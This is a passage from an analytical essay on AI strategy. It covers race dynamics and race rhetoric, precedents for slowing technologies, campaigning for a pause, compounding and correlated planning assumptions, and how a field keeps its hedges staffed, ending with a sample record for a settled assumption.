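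*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar result from a more detailed model of two states. In the model, racing to superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a state that races while the other pauses is more likely to win. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, the model's formulas imply that both should race if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, each should pause whatever the other does. In between, each should pause only if it expects the other to.

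Roussel and colleagues call this middle range the world of "Trust". A planner who tells a government in that position that its rival is certain to race gives it the belief that makes racing its best choice.

### Talk of a race

Researchers worried about this before language models were famous. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the story of a race as a danger separate from those of an actual race. They warned that competition could encourage people to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, and they looked for other ways to describe AI development.

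*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) explains how believing in an AI race could create one. A government that believes it is in a race invests more. Its rival sees the investment as a threat and invests more too, which then looks like proof that the race was real. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma.

In a 2025 paper on race rhetoric, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh went further, concluding that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Writing in The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent, and that the government mainly wants firms to adopt AI to help the economy. They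 think the race to AGI is real, but that it is between American companies.

The story has been useful to those companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Sam Altman warned American spy agencies in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that the safety bill SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI".

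*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how such arguments discourage regulation at home and reduce international initiatives to statements of principle. Arbel and Tokson quote Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, making the same kind of argument for the military: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

There is less evidence that the rhetoric has made China race. The best example in Transformer's article is a remark at a conference in Shanghai in 2025, just after the White House published a plan that began by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. One would expect the effect to begin this way, but the evidence is a single second-hand remark.

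The timing also counts against the strongest version of the claim. American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, yet Rendall and colleagues still see no clear sign that China is racing to superintelligence. If they are right, nine years of race talk have not produced that race, though they think it still might. Some Chinese companies want AGI, and Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. These sources overlap, because a co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote Transformer's article and Rendall and colleagues rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work.

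Forecasts from powerful people need particular care. When the head of a leading AI company predicts that companies won't slow down, that person is also helping to decide whether they do. Dario Amodei once compared AI progress to a bus that people could steer but not stop. By September 2026 he was asking companies to slow down, and several rivals agreed in public.

A planner with less power can still present the lack of a pause as an assumption, by writing "this plan assumes no pause" rather than "a pause is impossible." The stronger claim discourages readers from trying to bring about a pause, and her plan doesn't need it.

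### Technologies that people held back

Grace wrote the 2022 essay because people who feared extinction from AI had hardly considered slowing it down. They had worked for a decade and a half on the extraordinarily ambitious project of designing a perfectly good superintelligence, but they dismissed coordination as unrealistic. Grace had no firm view on whether slowing AI would work, but objected that people judged the two projects by such different standards.

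One reason for dismissing a slowdown is the belief that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. Grace lists many that people have held back or slowed over safety or ethics:

- **Vaccines.** American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.
- **Genetic engineering.** Researchers agreed to a moratorium on some early experiments with recombinant DNA, then to lasting guidelines that prohibited others.
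- **Human reproduction.** Scientists barely pursue cloning or genetic modification of people in any country. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison.
- **Energy and climate.** Nuclear power, fracking and geoengineering have all advanced more slowly than they could have.

Human reproduction is the most useful comparison, because countries with very different cultures reached similar limits on genetic modification without an explicit agreement, even though using it might have made them more competitive. Grace also notes that economic pressure can be weak even when nobody is resisting it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

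These examples refute the claim that a profitable technology is always developed as fast as possible. They are weaker evidence about AI, because no military was seeking human cloning and no company had promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on strep vaccines.

Grace also replies that coordination doesn't always require people to resist temptation. Almost nobody eats sand, even though no treaty forbids it, because people know it would do them no good. If building superintelligence would probably kill the builder, knowing that might be enough to stop most people from trying.

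Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute uses the same reasoning against the idea that democracies should secure a lead over China. In 2024 Amodei proposed a version of this idea called an "entente", in which allied democracies would develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Tegmark replies that a lead is no use if nobody can control what the leader builds. He calls the contest a suicide race and wants both sides to develop powerful tools they can control, without building uncontrollable systems.

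A reader objected that some people think permanent dictatorship is much more likely than losing control of AI. Tegmark answered that it would still be crazy for such a person to build AGI without a convincing plan for controlling it. This is a good answer to someone who has no such plan, but it will not persuade someone who thinks their plan has a 95% chance of working. In Grace's game, that person should build even if destruction means a loss of 100 units.

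### Support that people hide

An assumption can also look true because people who doubt it keep quiet. In a forum post, Leahy and Gabe, who want AGI development to stop, complain that many people in AI safety privately agree with them but think a stop is infeasible. According to the post, these people publicly support milder policies so that politicians will take them seriously, and politicians then tell Leahy and Gabe that only a small minority wants to stop.

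Suppose sixty of a hundred specialists want AI development to stop, but each will say so only after twenty others have. All sixty stay silent, and a minister who asks around concludes that the idea has no support. If twenty agreed to speak on the same day, the other forty would follow.

Leahy and Gabe call the silence lying, but several readers disagreed. One pointed out that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15. But that person should say they want $20 when asked, or nobody will learn how much support $20 has. Another reader asked whether most people at the organisations Leahy and Gabe criticise want a stop. If they don't, their silence is sincere and there is no hidden majority to reveal.

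### When effort is wasted or harmful

The calculation in favour of campaigning depends on d, and d may be zero. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, who expected attempts to slow AGI research through regulation to fail because voters, politicians and businesses like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. Byrnes also thought these attempts would make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. This second fear looks less serious now that more than a thousand employees of the leading companies have asked for the option to slow down. But no country has yet passed a law limiting how fast AI improves.

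A failed campaign may also make a later one less likely to succeed. Suppose a campaign has a 20% chance of raising the probability of an agreement by five percentage points. If failure does no harm, the average gain is one point. If failure makes politicians less willing to listen and lowers the probability by one point, the average gain falls to 0.2 points. For the campaign to be worthwhile, the agreement would then have to be worth 500 times the campaign's cost instead of 100 times. An early campaign is especially risky if people will remember that its warnings did not come true.

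A campaign for an agreement to slow down may instead lead one country to slow down alone. Suppose the campaign raises the chance of an agreement worth 100 units by one percentage point, but also raises the chance of a lone slowdown, which would do 50 units of harm, by two points. The expected benefit and harm cancel out. In the situation that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", a leader with a large enough advantage does best to pause, while a rival that fears catastrophe too little keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake.

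One-sided restraint may do less harm than it seems to, since followers have less to copy when a leader slows down. Arbel and Tokson point out that DeepSeek took only four months to match the approach of OpenAI's first reasoning model, although OpenAI had explained little about its methods.

In one of Grace's models, a player faces a rival that puts all its effort into speed, and an unsafe AI has a 7% chance of destroying everyone. If the player puts all its effort into safety, it gives up a 50% chance of winning, but half of the benefit of its safety work goes to the rival. The model finds that the player should still choose safety. This conclusion depends on the rival using that work, and Grace warns that the models are crude and sensitive to their inputs.

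### How to tell whether effort works

A planner can't check directly whether a campaign raised the chance of an agreement from 5% to 6%, because governments will either sign one or not, but she can look at the steps towards one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the US government will want a pause and, if it does, a 25% chance that the other conditions for an agreement will be met. The chance of an agreement is then 5%. If briefings raised the first chance to 25%, the chance of an agreement would rise to 6.25%.

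Roussel and colleagues offer some evidence that warnings change policy. Leading researchers signed public warnings in the spring of 2023. By the end of that year, the US president had issued an executive order on AI safety, 28 countries had signed a declaration about catastrophic risks, and Britain had founded an AI safety institute. But ChatGPT had appeared only a few months before the warnings and could have alarmed governments by itself. President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office, so even when warnings do change policy, the change can be brief.

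A fairer test would compare similar people who did and didn't hear the argument. An organisation with time to brief only fifty of a hundred congressional offices could choose them by lot, then count how many in each half support a bill. Twelve supporters in the briefed half and six in the other could easily be luck, but the same result in several rounds would be much less likely to be. Before a large campaign, the organisation could also ask independent forecasters how likely an agreement is with and without the campaign. Their answers would not prove anything, but forecasters have less reason than campaigners to exaggerate the difference.

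The claim about rhetoric needs evidence from China. If Chinese records showed officials citing American talk of a race when they approved a crash programme, or American restraint when they rejected one, planners would have good reason to think American rhetoric affects Chinese decisions. If the officials discussed only growth, chips and the military balance, changing the rhetoric would probably achieve little.

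A planner should decide in advance what would change her mind. If, after two years of well-funded briefings, the offices that received them were no more willing to act than those that didn't, she should stop paying for briefings as a way to make a pause more likely. She would then have to judge her other preparations by the ordinary threshold.

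## Holding several assumptions at once

The ordinary threshold applies to one assumption at a time, but most plans for AI rest on several. A plan that needs four things to be true can fail if any one of them is false.

Suppose a planner is 90% sure of each of four assumptions. Out of 100 equally likely futures, each assumption is false in ten. If all four are false in the same ten futures, all four hold in the other 90. If no two are false in the same future, all four hold in only 60. If the assumptions are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true wouldn't change her confidence in the rest, the chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%.

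| Credence in each of four assumptions | All four hold, if they fail in the same futures | If they are independent | If no two ever fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 60% |
| 95% | 95% | 81% | 80% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 96% |

To be 90% sure of the whole set when the assumptions are independent, she has to be about 97.4% sure of each.

A plan might need AGI to come from language models, without a sudden jump, while companies are still competing and no global halt has lasted a year. If these assumptions are independent and have credences of 80%, 90%, 95% and 95%, the chance that all four hold is 65%. If the plan also needs Donald Trump to be president when AGI arrives, which had a 38% chance in Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, the chance falls to 25%. Even if the assumptions are related, it can't exceed 38%, because a set of assumptions is never more likely to hold than its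 least likely member.

The threshold for dropping a specialised hedge depends only on the assumption it guards against. The chance that at least one assumption will fail matters for hedges that help whichever one fails, such as a cash reserve or a few capable staff who can change subject quickly. Suppose a reserve costs 1 unit and would avert 5 units of loss. A planner who considers one 90% assumption at a time expects the reserve to save half a unit on average, which is less than it costs, so she drops it. But with four independent assumptions, each 90% likely to hold, there is a 34% chance that at least one will fail, and the reserve saves 1.7 units on average.

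### How the assumptions affect each other

Multiplying separate probabilities can also mislead, because one event can make the next more likely. A dry hour, for example, is usually followed by another. If each of the five hours of a school sports day has a 90% chance of being dry, multiplying those chances gives a 59% chance that the whole day stays dry. But if each hour after the first has a 98% chance of being dry when the hour before it was dry, the chance is 83%.

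*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* describes two mistakes. People can make almost any event look improbable by splitting it into enough stages and avoiding high confidence in each, but they also often forget to multiply at all. The remedy is to estimate the probability of each stage assuming the earlier ones have happened. For assumptions A, B and C, a planner multiplies her credence in A by her credence in B if A is true, then by her credence in C if both are true.

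Short timelines make two of the assumptions in AI strategy more likely. If AGI arrives by January 2029, today's leaders will probably still be in office, and a rival to deep learning will have had little time to mature. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AGI comes that early, and that it would then have a 95% chance of being a language model, compared with 70% if it comes later. Overall, AGI has an 80% chance of being a language model. The chance that it is both early and a language model is 38%, compared with 32% if the two were unrelated.

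On the same estimates, if AGI is something other than a language model, there is a 90% chance that it arrives after January 2029. A three-year project on brain-like AI may therefore finish in time to be a useful hedge, even though it would be too slow in most scenarios where AGI arrives early.

A sudden acceleration undermines the assumption of gradual progress and may make a pause more likely by frightening people. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher sooner than the rest of the AI Futures Project's team, gave even odds that one would arrive before 2029. METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic then led Lifland and colleagues to their forecast of 2027. That forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but faster progress was Amodei's first reason for asking for a slowdown, so the estimate that brought the date forward also made the assumption less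 secure.

Suppose a sudden jump has a 10% chance. A global halt has a 20% chance if there is a jump and about a 3.3% chance otherwise, or 5% overall. The chance of gradual progress with no halt is then 87%, slightly more than the 85.5% it would be if jumps and halts were unrelated. But the chance of both a jump and a halt is 2%, four times the 0.5% it would be if they were unrelated. In that case, governments would need finished safeguards and working verification at the same time, and might have to ask the same few engineers for both.

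Besides alarm, the time governments need to pass laws affects whether they pace AI development. The Swift Centre's forecasters with the shortest timelines tended to give government pacing the lowest odds.

Oscar points out that ignoring these links can make the future look too dangerous. The riskiest futures are the most likely to produce a frightening incident, and therefore a slowdown. Suppose a fifth of futures carry a 60% risk of catastrophe and the rest carry 10%, and that a slowdown would halve the risk in either case. If a slowdown happens in half of the dangerous futures and a tenth of the others, the overall risk is 16.6%. A planner who combined the average risk with the average chance of a slowdown would get 18.2%.

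### Planning on unlikely assumptions

In a post on 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky warned people who think the likely futures are hopeless against assuming something convenient and planning for the world in which it is true. The post announced a "Death with Dignity" strategy for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its title was partly an April Fool's joke, but the argument was serious. Yudkowsky thought humanity very unlikely to survive advanced AI, and wanted people to stay mentally in the world they believed was real, however bad it looked.

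The danger grows with each assumption. A person might plan on companies cooperating, the first AGI being easy to align, and governments reacting sensibly. If each has a 30% chance and they are independent, the chance that all three hold is less than 3%. In the comments on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky's post, one reader recalls him saying that people can make an assumption like these "approximately once" before it becomes a bad idea.

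Yudkowsky proposed measuring progress by the logarithm of the odds of survival. On that scale, moving from odds of 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 counts as much as moving from 1:1 to 2:1. This can keep people working when their efforts barely change the chance of survival, without pretending that a plan will succeed. But the scale is a poor way to choose between gambles. A gamble with equal chances of leaving the probability of survival at 0.1% or 1% gives 0.55% on average, which is better than a certain 0.5%, but it has a lower average log odds.

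The reply takes its own slogan from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind can try to limit the damage, which usually only delays the loss. Or she can work out which unlikely cards, her "outs", would still let her win, and play as though she will draw one. The author agrees with Yudkowsky about the strategy but finds talk of dying demotivating.

Playing to an out has the higher expected value when effort would achieve nothing in the likely scenario. A project that would raise the chance of success by 10 percentage points in a scenario with a 5% chance adds half a point overall. But a different project that would add even 1 point in the other 95% of futures adds 0.95 points overall, almost twice as much. Multiplying probability by leverage in this way gives the wrong answer when a planner wrongly assumes the likely scenario is hopeless.

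The reply also distinguishes "comfortable improbabilities" from things that have to go right in any plan that avoids extinction. Its author thinks it reasonable to choose one of the necessary things and work on it, even if the others probably won't come together in time. This distinction is sound, because an assumption that every successful plan shares does not affect which plan is best. Suppose two plans both need a development that has a 10% chance of happening. If it happens, the first plan has a 30% chance of working. The second has a 40% chance, but only if another convenient thing also happens, which has a 50% chance. Overall, the first plan has a 3% chance of success and the second has a 2% chance. Doubling the chance of the shared development would double both figures and leave the first plan ahead.

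A researcher who studies how to detect deception in AI has to assume that companies will use the results. This is a reasonable assumption even for a pessimist, because most ways of making powerful AI safe require companies to use someone's safety research. But a plan that works only if one careful company is far ahead of its rivals depends on luck that many other plans don't need.

Convenient assumptions can also be pessimistic. Believing that no pause will ever come is depressing, but it lets a planner skip learning about treaties and inspections. Yudkowsky's warning applies to pessimistic assumptions as much as to hopeful ones.

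Readers of the reply also argued that a *Magic* player knows which cards are in her deck, but nobody knows all the ways the arrival of AI could go well. Someone who believes that only one drastic scheme can save the world may therefore ruin chances she never noticed, for example by turning AI researchers against safety work. One reader added that it is much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem.

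Yudkowsky is right about how to describe the world, and he is right that adding one optional assumption after another soon makes a plan worthless. But the reply is right about how to choose a project, provided that the planner knowingly adopts a single unlikely assumption and cannot do more good without it. Yudkowsky also hoped that people would be ready to use a favourable surprise, which requires somebody to keep skills and resources that look useless now.

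### Who keeps the hedges

Another reader of the reply expected that a hundred people who all played to their outs without shared leadership would work at cross-purposes. They could do much better by dividing the work.

In the earlier budget model, with equal stakes, a field with 100 units should spend 14 on an alternative that has a 20% chance. If the field has 100 researchers, 14 could work on the alternative full-time and become good at it while the other 86 ignore it, instead of everyone spending 14% of the week on it. A specialist can therefore treat a question as settled in her own work even if the field has not settled it.

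The arrangement depends on somebody counting the specialists. Suppose a smaller hedge needs two people out of a hundred, and each person independently has a 2% chance of taking it up. On average two will, but there is a 13% chance that nobody does. That chance is higher if everybody assumes that someone else has taken it up.

Shared opinions make gaps more likely. In the budget model, a planner should drop a hedge when her credence in the assumption passes about 92%. If a hundred people read the same forecasts and their credence rises from 90% to 93%, they may all drop the hedge in the same month. If their credences instead ranged from 80% to 99%, the same small shift would lead only some of them to drop it.

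Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks when people make the same mistakes. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. In March 2025, Todd correctly predicted that the main drivers of progress would keep working, but Todd's own forecasts of what AI could do by the end of 2026 were still too low. Leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated progress slightly. Someone who assumed that what these leaders expected within six months would take 6 to 18 months would have forecast well.

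Adding more forecasters helps less when they share errors. If ten equally good forecasters make errors with a correlation of 0.5, their average is about as reliable as the average of two independent forecasters. So a field in which everyone agrees that a hedge is unnecessary may have little more evidence than one well-informed person.

Shared funders create a similar weakness. Suppose three small groups work on an unfashionable approach, and any funder has a 20% chance of leaving the subject in a given year. If each group has its own funder and the funders decide independently, the chance that all three lose their funding that year is 0.8%. If one funder supports all three, the chance is 20%, although an outsider would still see three groups.

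One organisation's decision can also shrink a field. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put policy, communications and technical governance ahead of technical alignment research. It still planned to do some research, and it could reasonably think its staff would do more good by talking to governments. But the change left agent foundations without its main institutional backer. In interpretability, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had good reasons to turn towards work with quicker results, but together they left fewer people trying to explain whole networks.

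Current figures on how AI safety staff and money are divided among such approaches are hard to find. Totals would not be enough anyway, because the field can grow every year while one of its hedges loses its last specialist. Whoever tracks the field needs to know, for each hedge, how many people could do the work, who pays them, when their funding ends and who could train a successor. Large funders are well placed to collect this information because they see who applies. But a funder's list will miss whatever the funder overlooks, so it should compare its list with that of at least one funder that disagrees with it.

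Governments already do part of this job. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* combines uncertainties, such as how fast AI improves and who controls it, into five contrasting futures for testing policies. Each has to be internally coherent, so officials must consider how one assumption affects another. The scenarios overlap, and the real future could move from one to another, so a planner should not give them probabilities that add up to 100%. They also leave out any UK policy response, which makes them useful for comparing responses, but somebody still has to check that people are working on the hedges they suggest.

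### A record for a settled assumption

A planner who settles a question can leave a record for whoever has to reopen it. The record below, as a funder might have written it in December 2026, covers the assumption that no global halt is coming. Under that assumption, the funder would stop designing a permanent organisation to run a halt for decades. The design work costs 1 unit and would avert 10 units of loss if a halt came, so the funder can justify stopping once it is more than 90% confident that no halt is coming, even if it would get no warning of one. The time needed to restart the work and the date it would be needed by are guesses.

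| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | No global halt to frontier AI development will last a year or more before AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Credence | 95%, with 90–98% defensible |
| Related assumptions | A sudden jump in capability would make a halt more likely. An earlier arrival would leave less time to arrange one |
| Dropped hedge | Design of a permanent organisation to run a halt lasting decades |
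| Hedges kept | Verification technology, and one person to keep a treaty draft current |
| Restart time | 12 months, if two of the original designers are still available |
| When the dropped hedge would be needed | About a year after a halt began |
| Signposts | The US and China open official talks on limiting AI capabilities; an AI system causes a disaster that kills more than 100 people; an expert panel puts the chance of a year's delay from pacing above 35% |
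| Review date | 8 June 2027, or within two weeks of any signpost |
| Person responsible | A named member of staff whose own project does not depend on the claim |

The claim specifies a length and an endpoint so that people cannot argue later about whether a three-month delay refuted it. The existing US–China channel for AI incidents would not count as the first signpost, because neither government has to limit anything to use it.

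A signpost can justify reopening the question without proving the assumption false. Suppose official talks on limits would precede the halt in 80% of the futures that lead to a long one, and would take place in 10% of the other futures. If talks began, the chance of a long halt would rise from 5% to about 30%. The funder's credence in the assumption would fall to about 70%, well below the threshold, so she should restart the design work at once.

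The funder should also decide what happens if everyone forgets the review. Under Britain's Ten Year Rule, the assumption of peace renewed automatically every day unless ministers acted. This record would work better with the opposite default, so that if nobody signs a renewal by 8 June 2027, the assumption lapses and the money for the dropped hedge is released again.
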